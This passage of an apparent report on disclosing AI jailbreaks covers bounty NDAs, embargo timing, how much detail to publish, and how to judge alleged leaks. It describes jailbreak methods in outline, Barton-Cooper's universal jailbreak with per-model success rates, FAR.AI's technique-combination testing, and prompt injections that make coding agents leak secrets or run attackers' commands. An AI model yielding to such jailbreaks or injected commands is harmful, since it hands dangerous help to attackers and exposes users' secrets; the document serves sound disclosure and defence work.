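Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may disclose that the programme exists and that they are part of it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers or models, or the names of other participants. They also need permission to disclose "any other information related to the Program", which seems broad enough to stop a participant from complaining publicly if Anthropic took six months to reply to her.

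Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It could therefore publish an article about a jailbreak while the person who found it still needed permission to mention it.

OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 biology round covered communications as well as findings. Under that wording, a participant who thought OpenAI had graded her unfairly couldn't show anyone their emails. OpenAI still requires an NDA for the permanent programme, so an applicant should check whether it also covers communications.

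Even without signing an NDA, a tester may be agreeing to keep a flaw confidential for a long time. In its security bounty rules, OpenAI tells testers to keep details confidential until its security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The rules don't give testers permission to publish if OpenAI misses that target. In its own security bounty, Anthropic supports publication in principle but asks testers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no time limit for doing so.

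A contract with 0DIN can have a similar effect. 0DIN gives developers up to 120 days to repair a flaw in an application built on a model, and then publishes. It sets no such limit for a flaw in the model itself, and waits until it decides, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. If a jailbreak works on four popular models and three developers block it, the tester may have to stay silent because it still works on the fourth.

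A company may offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow its rules. OpenAI offers it for research into model issues, even though its security bounty doesn't pay for them. Under its own security bounty, Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, so a tester could still lose her account. It is also doubtful whether the promise covers jailbreaks, since the programme excludes them.

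### The argument over NDAs

Developers have good reasons to require some secrecy in a biology bounty. Participants try to extract information that could help someone build a weapon, and a developer could hardly send strangers a list of harmful questions without asking them to keep it private. If the questions leaked, a tester could also write a prompt that worked on those questions and little else, and the developer would then pay for it as a "universal" jailbreak.

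Anthropic also sometimes uses its programme to test classifiers that it hopes to launch. Details of how these behave could help attackers and competitors if released early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose the current NDAs, accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has had time to fix it could cause serious harm.

But these reasons call for secrecy about different things and for different lengths of time. Most facts about an unreleased model stop being sensitive soon after its launch, whereas instructions for making a pathogen should stay private indefinitely. The method behind a resolved jailbreak falls in between, because fixes are often partial and someone who knows the old method may be able to write a new version that works. That could justify withholding the prompt for years, but it isn't a reason to stop a tester from telling the public that the jailbreak existed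 or how long the developer took to deal with it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs mainly protect the companies' reputations. They can't prove what the companies intended, but they are right that if testers can't discuss even resolved jailbreaks, governments and users have to rely on developers to tell them how common jailbreaks are and how quickly companies respond.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", particularly when the organisation may not pay. Her objection is most persuasive when the tester already has a finding, because the tester then gives the developer something valuable and gives up the right to talk about it in exchange for a chance of payment. It is less persuasive when the tester joins before finding anything and receives secret questions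 and free access to a model, because the developer is then trusting the tester with something too.

Strict terms may also drive testers away. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. One user was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stay away. People who signed are also underrepresented in such discussions because they promised not to discuss what happened.

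An NDA binds only those who sign it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. If terms are so strict that careful testers refuse them, the developer loses reports from the people most likely to have kept the details private. Higher rewards may bring some of these testers back, but they don't help those whose careers depend on publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer narrower NDAs and an independent clearing house for reports.

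### When one jailbreak works on several developers' models

A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty might find a universal jailbreak that also works on GPT-5.6 and Grok. On a literal reading of her NDA, she can't tell OpenAI or SpaceXAI without Anthropic's consent, because that would disclose the jailbreak outside the programme. She might argue that its success on GPT-5.6 is a separate finding about a different company's model, but she can't report that finding usefully without revealing the technique she gave to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this situation legally ambiguous.

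Joining OpenAI's bounty doesn't solve the problem, because its NDA would govern what she and OpenAI tell each other but couldn't release her from a promise to Anthropic. She might be unable to claim both rewards, worth up to $85,000 together, for the same technique. The public would be harmed more than she would, because two companies would keep offering a model with a dangerous weakness that a third company had already heard about.

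Anthropic takes almost the opposite position in its other programmes. It promises security bounty participants that it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In its general disclosure policy, updated in February 2025, it asks testers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one separately. The Fable 5 programme explicitly lets testers report the same jailbreak to other developers.

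Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and biology programmes to outside pressure after the US government acted against Fable 5, and the timing is consistent with this. Biological information may also justify tighter access controls, but that is a poor reason to withhold a jailbreak from another developer's safety team, which needs it for the same purpose as Anthropic's team does.

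The first developer could pass on the warning itself. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement between its members. A participant can ask her developer to use the agreement and to confirm that it has done so. She cannot check this independently, however, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish figures on how much they use the agreement.

A tester who hasn't signed anything can still try the technique on other models and tell every affected developer before applying to a bounty program. Anthropic or 0DIN might then refuse to pay for it, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and 0DIN only for unreported ones.

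Before signing, she could instead ask the bounty programme to agree in writing that she may inform any developer whose model is vulnerable. She should also ask whether the NDA covers jailbreaks she found before she joined. If the programme refuses, she will know what signing would restrict while she can still decline. Getting permission afterwards may be much harder, since the programme will already have her report.

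### If the programme rejects the report

A rejection doesn't necessarily free the tester to publish. Anthropic's published terms for its biology bounty make no exception for rejected reports, so if Anthropic decided that a jailbreak wasn't detailed enough to earn a reward, the participant would still need consent to describe it. Critics of OpenAI's biology bounty on Hacker News similarly complained that participants had no recourse if the company turned them down.

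A tester's main protection would be a clear explanation of the decision, which only some programmes offer. OpenAI promises testers a detailed explanation when it lowers the priority of a report to its security bounty. The biology bounties leave more to the company's discretion. Participants should therefore ask in advance whether they will learn why a report failed and whether anyone outside the grading team can review the decision.

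Testers are in a slightly better position under Anthropic's security bounty. If the company replies that a finding is not a vulnerability, the tester can ask it to confirm that she may publish. Anthropic would have little basis for insisting on secrecy about something it had just called harmless. She should still wait for the answer, because she could lose a reward or her access to the programme if she publishes without it.

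0DIN has the clearest terms on when confidentiality ends. It asks for confidentiality during a two-week validation period and extends this only if the tester accepts a contract. A tester whose report fails validation can take it elsewhere after the two weeks. However, Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, keeps permission to use what she submitted, which is another reason to send the abstract first.

### Choosing a channel in practice

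Where to report a jailbreak depends mainly on which models it affects and what the tester wants in return. The following cases assume she hasn't signed any agreement.

Someone who finds a cyber jailbreak that works on both Fable 5 and Gemini can report it to Anthropic's cyber programme without giving up the right to tell Google. For Gemini, she can use FLARE-AI to reach CERT/CC, since she can't describe the method through Google's feedback buttons. She will earn nothing, but both companies will have a chance to act and she can still publish later. If she needs money, she could approach 0DIN first. That would delay any warning to the developers, so it is a bad choice for a jailbreak that seems immediately dangerous.

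A biology jailbreak that works only on Claude suits Anthropic's bounty better. The reward is substantial, no other developer needs to know, and the most sensitive details should stay private anyway. An academic who must publish to keep her job should still negotiate permission to publish a general account before she signs. If Anthropic refuses, she can email the jailbreak to the company instead, but she should ask which confidentiality rules apply to emailed reports.

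For a jailbreak that works only on Grok, the obvious first step is to email SpaceXAI's safety address, and the next is to contact CERT/CC if nobody answers. Before sending that email, the tester needs to decide whether to try 0DIN, because 0DIN may then treat the flaw as already reported and therefore ineligible.

The wording of the report matters in all these cases because OpenAI and Anthropic both deny safe harbour to anyone who attaches threats or conditions to a disclosure. Anthropic's rules also specifically forbid demanding payment for it. A tester can ask whether a report qualifies for a reward and mention that she hopes to publish. She shouldn't make the technical details conditional on the answer, or suggest that she will post the jailbreak if the company doesn't pay.

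## Setting an embargo and deciding what to publish

A tester who has signed no NDA can usually choose her own publication date, although the people who run the channel she reports through may ask her to wait. She should choose the date before she reports the flaw and state it in her first message, as her normal practice. If she doesn't mention publication until after an argument about severity or payment, the developer may take it as a threat.

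She also has to decide how much to reveal, and she can publish different parts of a finding on different dates. She might announce within a week that a jailbreak exists, describe it in general terms two months later, and never release the prompt.

### When the clock starts and stops

Transluce's 60-day limit and the 90-day limit common in software both start on the day the finder notifies the developer. The table compares Transluce's policy with Project Zero's, as described in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025).

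| | Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Project Zero, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock starts | On notice to the developer | On notice to the vendor |
| Limit | 60 days | 90 days |
| Extension | By mutual agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw | 14 days, if the vendor has a patch scheduled |
| Extra time after a fix | None specified | 30 days for others to install it |

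Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027, so the two periods will be the same length. But Transluce promises only that it will generally not hold a finding back for longer than 60 days, so it can publish sooner, whereas Project Zero's vendors could count on the full 90 days to produce a patch. A tester who borrows either number should tell the developer whether it is a maximum or a guaranteed minimum.

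A shorter embargo makes sense for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch on a new filter for everyone at once. Software users have to install a patch, and Hackaday notes that even an extra 30 days left companies further down the supply chain racing to test and distribute one. Anthropic had a new filter ready less than three weeks after the US government's order against Fable 5, although few reports will get that much attention. Retraining a model takes longer, though. Some customers also use a model through another company's platform, so Transluce may notify those platforms too.

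The embargo should start when the tester sends a usable report to the developer's published address, whether or not anyone replies. Otherwise a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by ignoring its email. The tester should still send a reminder and try an intermediary such as CERT/CC before the deadline, since the first message may have gone to a mailbox nobody checks.

If a jailbreak affects several companies, the red-teamer should notify them all within a few days and give them the same publication date, with the embargo counted from the last notice. If the dates differed, the first publication would expose every model whose developer was still under embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to notify all the companies at the same time, under one limited embargo.

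A developer that asks for more time should say what it is changing and when it expects to finish. If it misses that date, the tester has little reason to grant a second extension. She can end the embargo early if somebody else publishes the flaw or attackers are already using it, but she should then release only the details that users need or that are already public. For example, if somebody else has described the method in general terms, she shouldn't post her prompts.

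Without a deadline, the wait can be longer. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* (2025) lists a low-severity finding as disclosed on 13 March 2025 and published on 26 July, 135 days later.

Transluce makes an exception that may leave a company without notice if it has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects the tester, but the company's users lose the benefit of a warning. For a dangerous jailbreak, it would be better to warn the company through an intermediary that doesn't reveal who found it.

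### What counts as fixed

Many embargoes end when the developer fixes the flaw, but a developer can block every prompt in a report and leave the underlying technique working.

This happens in ordinary software too. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes an attack on Ruby programs that Luke Jahnke published in 2018. The attack strung together pieces of code that were already in the program. Maintainers changed enough of those pieces to break the attack, but Jahnke later built a new one from pieces they had left unchanged. PentesterLab advises against patching merely to break the published exploit.

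A tester can check whether a fix blocks a technique or only the prompts she reported by keeping some of her prompts back. Suppose she has 40 prompts that use the same technique and gives the developer 30. If none of the 30 work after the fix but 6 of the other 10 still do, the developer has not blocked the technique. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack strings for this purpose. The developer should still get a representative selection, because it can't be expected to block a type of prompt it has never seen.

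Even a filter that works on new prompts will usually let a few through. If it blocks 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter is still useful, since the developer may notice the failures and suspend the account. It would be much less effective against an attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts.

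Whether a jailbreak works can also depend on the model's settings. When Barton-Cooper tried one jailbreak on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, it worked on about 20% of harmful requests when the model's reasoning mode was off, but on none when it was on. A tester who had reasoning off could therefore honestly report a vulnerability that the developer, testing with reasoning on, could honestly deny.

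Almost no embargo would end if "fixed" meant that no jailbreak of the same kind would ever work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, even though the developers' safety work had made the attacks much harder. He gave the talk around the release of GPT-5, and FAR.AI has since failed to find a universal jailbreak for two newer models.

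It helps if the tester and developer agree on a measurable target at the start. They might count the flaw as mitigated once fewer than 2% of the held-back prompts work over a stated number of attempts, with the product's normal settings. The tester could then publish a general description of the flaw, but should keep the prompts private for longer because variations on them may still work. If the developer doesn't reach the target, the deadline still applies.

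### Five levels of detail

A tester can publish anything from a one-line warning to a full transcript. For the retired-detective jailbreak of the bookshop's assistant, the five levels would be:

- **Existence:** customers can make the assistant give away endings.
- **Class:** the flaw involves role play.
- **Method:** the customer asks the assistant to play a retired detective remembering the case.
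- **Working prompts:** the exact messages that the customer typed.
- **Harmful outputs:** the assistant's replies, with the murderers' names.

The next table shows what different readers would gain from each level if the information were dangerous. "Defenders" includes other developers and companies that build products on the model.

| Level | Defenders | Buyers | Policymakers | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
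| Existence | A reason to ask for details | A warning about a product | Counts of flaws and repair times | A product to try |
| Class | A type of attack to test for | Some idea whether their own use is affected | Evidence of whether the problem is industry-wide | A narrower search |
| Method | Enough to design filters and tests | Little more | Little more | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild the jailbreak |
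| Working prompts | An exact test of a fix | A way to test the product themselves | Little more | An attack that needs no skill |
| Harmful outputs | Evidence of severity | Almost nothing | Evidence that an expert's summary could replace | The dangerous information, with no model needed |

Buyers and policymakers get most of what they need from the first two levels, while the risk rises steeply after that. Developers need the prompts, but the tester can send those privately.

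Publishing only that a flaw exists has a recent precedent in software. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, after about a week, that it has found a flaw in a named product. Hackaday explains that this lets companies using the product prepare for a fix. With a similar notice about a model, a hospital could have staff ready to test an update.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document it published with the model in July 2026, disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The card did not include a prompt that readers could copy.

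Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar limits on what to publish. Their NDAs would keep full prompts and harmful outputs private but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. They also want a clearing house to publish how often testers find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Policymakers would learn more from those figures than from most individual jailbreak reports.

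A higher level isn't always more dangerous to publish. For sycophancy, the prompts and outputs are usually harmless, and readers need them to judge whether the model is flattering someone or being kind. Withholding them would make the tester's claim harder to check without protecting anyone. Some jailbreak methods are so simple that describing them gives away the prompt, so the description and the prompt should have the same publication date.

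### Arguments for publishing early

People usually defend early publication by arguing that it lets users choose safer products, that it forces unresponsive developers to act, and that attackers may already know the flaw. These arguments can be tested on a jailbreak whose success rate a new filter has cut from 80% to 2%, with no prospect of reaching zero.

The argument from user choice is stronger when no complete fix is coming, because waiting won't give users a safe version of the product and their real alternative is another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model, which doesn't let buyers compare companies. FAR.AI built its leaderboard to allow that comparison and hold developers accountable.

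A buyer may not care whether a model helps strangers make weapons, since the buyer isn't the person at risk. A retailer might prefer the less secure model if it is cheaper or refuses fewer harmless questions. Publicity about misuse probably works better on regulators and on large customers worried about their reputations. Buyers can compare models using only the attacks' success rates, so helping them choose never justifies releasing a prompt.

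A fixed publication date can force a developer to act. If a company has done nothing about a jailbreak, the deadline gives it a reason to at least add a filter that cuts the success rate to, say, 2%. After that, the threat of publication achieves much less, because blocking the remaining attempts is an unsolved research problem that the company can't be pressured into solving by a set date. The tester can still report that 2% of attempts succeed, so that the company doesn't describe the jailbreak as fixed.

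The claim that attackers already know is sometimes true. Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak relied on a similar idea to one that Pliny the Liberator published, although neither had copied the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a report that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking. If organised groups are looking for jailbreaks, a tester shouldn't assume that hers is secret just because she hasn't told anybody.

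But a technique that a few attackers know isn't necessarily known to all of them. The Boko Haram report also suggests that some dangerous people need lessons, which a published prompt would make much shorter. After a partial fix, an attacker who knows the original prompt may not know which 2% of variations still work. The tester would need evidence that those variations were circulating before she could justify publishing them on the grounds that attackers already know them.

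### Arguments for waiting

The main argument for an embargo is that people can copy a published prompt immediately. On a hosted model, the developer can also block the prompt, perhaps within hours. An embargo is most valuable before that first filter is in place. Afterwards, it mainly keeps people from using variations that still work, and a tester can do the same by publishing everything except the prompts.

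Developers cannot fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Apple faced a similar problem with a flaw in the first code an iPhone runs at startup. That code is built permanently into the chip, so no software update can remove the flaw from the affected phones, the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11 series. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the security firm Paradigm Shift told Apple first and coordinated publication with it, then released the complete attack code.

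Advance notice was useful even though Apple couldn't patch the phones, because it gave the company time to prepare its advice to customers. Publication also let owners protect themselves by switching to phones with newer chips, which are safe. Releasing the code is harder to defend, but the attack works over USB, so an attacker would normally need the phone in hand. By contrast, someone can use a jailbreak of an open-weight model without going near a victim.

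An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model cannot last until every copy is repaired. It can still give the developer time to warn companies that host the model, so that they can add filters to their services. When the embargo ends, the tester can publish the flaw's existence and its class. If the method gives real help with a weapon, she should withhold it indefinitely, because waiting will not make it safer to release.

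A jailbreak adds little for a skilled attacker who has the model's weights, because that attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing. It adds much more for people who can paste in a prompt but can't train a model, and there are many more of them.

### Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak

Barton-Cooper's jailbreak shows that a standard deadline can be a poor fit for a flaw that affects many companies. In August 2025 he was building tools to monitor AI systems and planned to release the code. On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the prompts in the code. Within two or three hours he had turned that prompt into a reliable jailbreak of one model, and about three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

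He began contacting developers that month, using official channels when he could find them and informal ones otherwise. His October report to SpaceXAI received the automated reply described earlier. Some developers fixed the flaw, while others released new models that still had it.

He published an account in 2026, long after a 60- or 90-day embargo would have ended. By then he had tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. On the nine most vulnerable models, it worked for 84% to 100% of the requests. It never fully succeeded on three recent Anthropic models. An Anthropic model scored the answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the biological answers from two companies' models and found extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics, although some instructions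 were incomplete or scientifically wrong.

Barton-Cooper published the success rates and a high-level description, and withheld the prompt. He gave these reasons:

- Researchers had already documented every component of the technique, so a general description revealed nothing new.
- The results for each model would help developers and inform the public.
- The prompt was the most dangerous part, because anyone could insert a harmful request into it and reuse it.

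He had doubts about publishing even this much. Naming the weakest models creates pressure to improve them, but it also tells attackers where to start. He offered a fuller version to affected developers and government AI safety institutes, which had to give their name, organisation and intended use. This is a sensible way to give defenders more information than the public, but it lets one researcher decide who qualifies as a defender.

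His first reason is weaker than it sounds. The components had been public for years, and several models could resist each one separately, but the combination still worked. The valuable information was therefore how to combine them, and he was right to redact it.

The case also shows how little a tester may learn about a fix. SpaceXAI's Grok models were among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025 and much more resistant when he tested them again. The company may have acted on his report, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. Its silence didn't prove that nobody was working on the problem.

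### Pliny the Liberator's decision to withhold

Pliny has generally been much quicker to publish. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, he announced a jailbreak on X almost immediately. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) notes that OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge, which would have given him a private alternative to posting it.

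On 24 July 2026 he announced he would withhold a universal jailbreak because he feared releasing it would lead to more model bans. The Fable 5 suspension had made this fear reasonable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, complained in June that officials looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

His stated reason was what governments might do to the models, whereas Barton-Cooper was worried about what attackers might do with the prompt. Both reasons lead to the same amount of public detail, but they affect private reporting differently. A tester who fears attackers will want the developer to have the prompt as soon as possible. One who fears a ban may hesitate to tell even the developer in case the report reaches officials, leaving the flaw open for the next person who finds it.

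An announcement without details is also hard to evaluate, and it gives the developer nothing to repair. Anthropic had disputed Pliny's claim about Fable 5 only weeks earlier. Pliny could have kept the jailbreak from the public and still let an independent tester confirm that it worked.

If testers expect governments to respond to a jailbreak by withdrawing the model, more of them may not report the ones they find. Officials would then see fewer reports and might conclude that models had become safer. One man's announcement can't show how common this is, but a government that wants to hear about jailbreaks should take the possibility seriously.

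### Publishing when the developer doesn't fix the flaw

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of posts about flaws in AI agents, most of them tools that write code. He wrote in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), on his blog Embrace the Red, that he had found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to the vendors. Many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, a few stopped answering, and some flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

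Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and smaller companies. Many concern prompt injections that make an agent leak a programmer's secrets or run an attacker's commands. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) describes one aim of the project as exposing unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action".

Rehberger's account is clearer evidence of neglect than of outright refusal, and it gives only his side. It also doesn't establish that publication caused later fixes. According to two of the titles, the vendor had fixed the flaw, and many vendors had acted before the series started, when the prospect of publication may have helped. Even so, he had given the vendors a chance to respond, and further silence would have left their customers unaware of the risk.

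He published far more detail than Barton-Cooper did, which is partly justified because programmers who know how an attack works can protect themselves. They can turn off a feature, keep secrets away from the agent or insist on approving its commands, whereas the public has no equivalent defence against someone else's jailbreak for making a weapon. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, noted that people had been discussing these prompt-injection problems for almost three years. An embargo until somebody solved prompt injection would have kept all 29 posts private, including those about flaws that vendors could repair in days.

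An explicit refusal is easier to deal with than silence because the tester no longer has to guess whether a fix is coming. If a developer replies that the behaviour is intended or out of scope, the tester should ask whether it plans any other mitigation and tell it when she will publish. She can then describe the flaw and quote the developer's reason for refusing, so that readers can judge it. The refusal doesn't make a dangerous prompt safer to post. It may be a reason to withhold the prompt for longer, since the developer has confirmed that it won't block it.

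## Establishing that a tester broke the disclosure rules

When an exploit appears in public soon after a tester reported it, the developer will probably suspect her. Whoever judges the accusation (the arbiter) may work for the developer, for a bounty platform or for neither. In each case, the developer should have to show five things:

- The rule applied to the tester at the time.
- The rule covered the information that came out.
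- The tester published the information or passed it on.
- She didn't have permission.
- The information wasn't already public.

Most of this is easy to check for a code defect. The report names a program, a version and a faulty function, so investigators can check whether a published exploit attacks that function. A jailbreak report can't identify a faulty function, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the rule covered the model's output and whether it was new.

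Pseudonyms make it hard to connect a tester to a post. Anthropic requires participants in its biology bounty to open their model accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, so the company can match its logs to a participant. But it can't tell from the alias who runs an account on X. If two people found a jailbreak together and only one signed the NDA, the other may have been free to publish.

A paraphrase may reveal the whole method or only the general class of the flaw. An arbiter who can't tell how much a post reveals could run a small trial. The arbiter would give the paraphrase to several competent testers who haven't seen the report, and nothing to several others. Both groups would then try to rebuild the jailbreak using harmless requests. If they do equally well, the post revealed little.

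Permission to publish can be just as unclear. A developer may agree to "a high-level description" and then object that the tester's version is too detailed, because there is no settled convention for how much detail the phrase allows. If the developer chose the wording, the tester should get the benefit of the doubt.

Deciding whether a jailbreak was already public can also be hard. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was an unpublished combination of public components. The rule may not make an exception for public material either. One stated aim of Anthropic's biology bounty is to collect publicly available jailbreaks, yet its list of things participants may not disclose doesn't exempt them. Read literally, the terms would stop a participant from mentioning a jailbreak she had found on a public forum and then reported. An arbiter should be reluctant to call that a breach, since the jailbreak was already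 public.

### Whether two exploits are the same

Two exploits can count as the same because one fix stops both or because one derives from the other. The people running a bounty need to know whether one fix stops both when they decide whether to pay twice. An arbiter judging a leak needs to know whether one exploit derives from the other, since two people who have never met can find jailbreaks that the same filter blocks.

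*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's test of leading models, measures the similarity of two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. Suppose one bookshop prompt combines the retired detective, a false claim to be the novel's editor and a follow-up question. Another combines the detective, the same false claim and a request to answer in Latin. They share two techniques out of four, so their similarity is 0.5.

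The measure first discards any technique that every jailbreak in the pool uses. An arbiter should do the same, because a technique that everyone uses is no evidence of where a prompt came from. Even an overlap of 1 doesn't prove copying, and the score depends on how finely someone divides the techniques. A prompt with a retired judge matches if "role play" and "retired detective" count as one technique, but matches only in part if they count separately.

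Broad similarities are particularly weak evidence. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected from bounty reports, government institutes and published research, 19 were of one broad type, so two drawn at random would both be of that type about 45% of the time.

Shared details that don't affect whether an exploit works are much better evidence of copying than a shared technique. People independently find techniques that work, but they are unlikely to make the same spelling mistake or invent a retired detective with the same odd surname. The absence of such matches proves little, since a careful leaker would rewrite the prompt.

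### How often people find the same flaw independently

Two studies from 2017 measured how often flaws in ordinary software are rediscovered. In one, RAND, a US research organisation, examined a private collection of exploits for flaws that vendors didn't know about. According to CyberScoop, other people had found about 5.7% of the flaws after a year and 40% after 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library. Of these, 12.7% had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

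The studies' results differ partly because they counted different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws that someone was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws, which may be easier to find. In The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University points out that RAND counted only rediscoveries that became public. A government or criminal group that found the same flaw and said nothing would not appear in the figures, so the true rediscovery rate was probably higher.

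Herr and colleagues' higher estimate, that people rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, also needed correcting. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. An arbiter can make the same mistake by counting five reports of a jailbreak as five discoveries without checking who sent them.

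Even a short embargo leaves time for someone else to find the same flaw independently. In Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which amounts to roughly 6% of Chrome flaws and 13% of Android flaws. One reason so many came early may be that people stop looking for a flaw once it is fixed.

Neither study covers jailbreaks, and both predate the AI tools that helped eleven people report the same online-store flaw in six weeks. 0DIN expects duplicates. Under its terms, two testers who report the same jailbreak of medium or higher severity within seven days split the bounty. For low-severity findings, the terms even specify what the third person to report one gets.

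Timing can be misleading evidence of a leak, as Hyunwoo Kim's broken Linux embargo shows. The exploit appeared on 7 May, the same day that Kim sent the details to a private mailing list for distributors. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim had earlier submitted patches to the public mailing list for kernel networking developers, so an outsider could have derived the exploit from those. Kim called the publication independent, whereas LWN wrote that nobody yet knew whether it was a parallel discovery. On that evidence, an arbiter could not have found anyone on the private list guilty of leaking the exploit.

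### FAR.AI's test and what it implies about coincidence

FAR.AI's July 2026 test helps show how easily a second person might find a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find some of these techniques in about fifteen minutes of searching.

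Twenty-three of the techniques could carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest supported or disguised it. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team then tested all 1,500 on each model in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight harmful requests in each of five areas of risk, and had to succeed on at least four of the eight to continue in that area.
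2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the area and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the area. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
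| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The totals may be too low, because the automated judges missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. But many of the 448 are variations on each other. A stricter cost estimate discounts near-duplicates and requires the attacker to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. It comes to $102 to $206 for Grok in the four areas where random search found any jailbreaks. Both estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

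On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one area. So if a tester reports a universal jailbreak of Grok and a stranger posts one the following week, that is little reason to suspect the tester.

An exact match between a published jailbreak and the tester's would be much more suspicious. A large supply of jailbreaks makes it more likely that someone else has found one, but the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so two people are unlikely to choose the same one by chance, let alone write it in the same words.

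Most disputes will fall between these extremes, with two prompts that share a main technique. If testers picked at random from the 23 techniques that can carry a request, any two would match about 4% of the time. But if 50 other people were looking for exploits, the chance that at least one matched the accused tester would be about 89%. Real testers favour techniques that work, which raises the chance further. An arbiter therefore needs to know how many people were looking, but usually nobody knows the exact number.

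A match on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol deserves more suspicion than one on Grok. A match on a biology jailbreak also deserves more suspicion, because FAR.AI's random search found no universal ones on any of the four models. However, FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies, so other people may find jailbreaks that it missed.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, uses the probability that a flaw will be rediscovered to measure how hard it is to find. An arbiter can do the reverse, using the developer's own rating of how hard the jailbreak was to discover to judge how likely it is that someone else found it too. If the developer rated it easy to find before the dispute, it can't convincingly argue afterwards that only the accused could have found it.

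### From a resemblance to a probability

In a hypothetical case, a tester privately reports a jailbreak prompt about a retired detective, and nine days later a pseudonymous account posts a similar one. In both prompts the detective is dictating his memoirs to a secretary, which seems too odd to be a coincidence.

Before comparing the prompts, the arbiter thinks there is a 20% chance that the post came from a leak of the report and an 80% chance that it was a rediscovery. She estimates that 90% of leaked versions would keep the secretary, and that 5% of independent ones would have her too. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be leaks, of which 180 would include the secretary. The other 800 would be rediscoveries, of which 40 would include her. The probability of a leak is therefore

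180 / (180 + 40) ≈ 82%.

But suppose memoirs are a fairly natural thing to ask a retired detective about, and 30% of independent versions include the secretary. There would then be 240 innocent matches instead of 40, and the probability would be

180 / (180 + 240) ≈ 43%.

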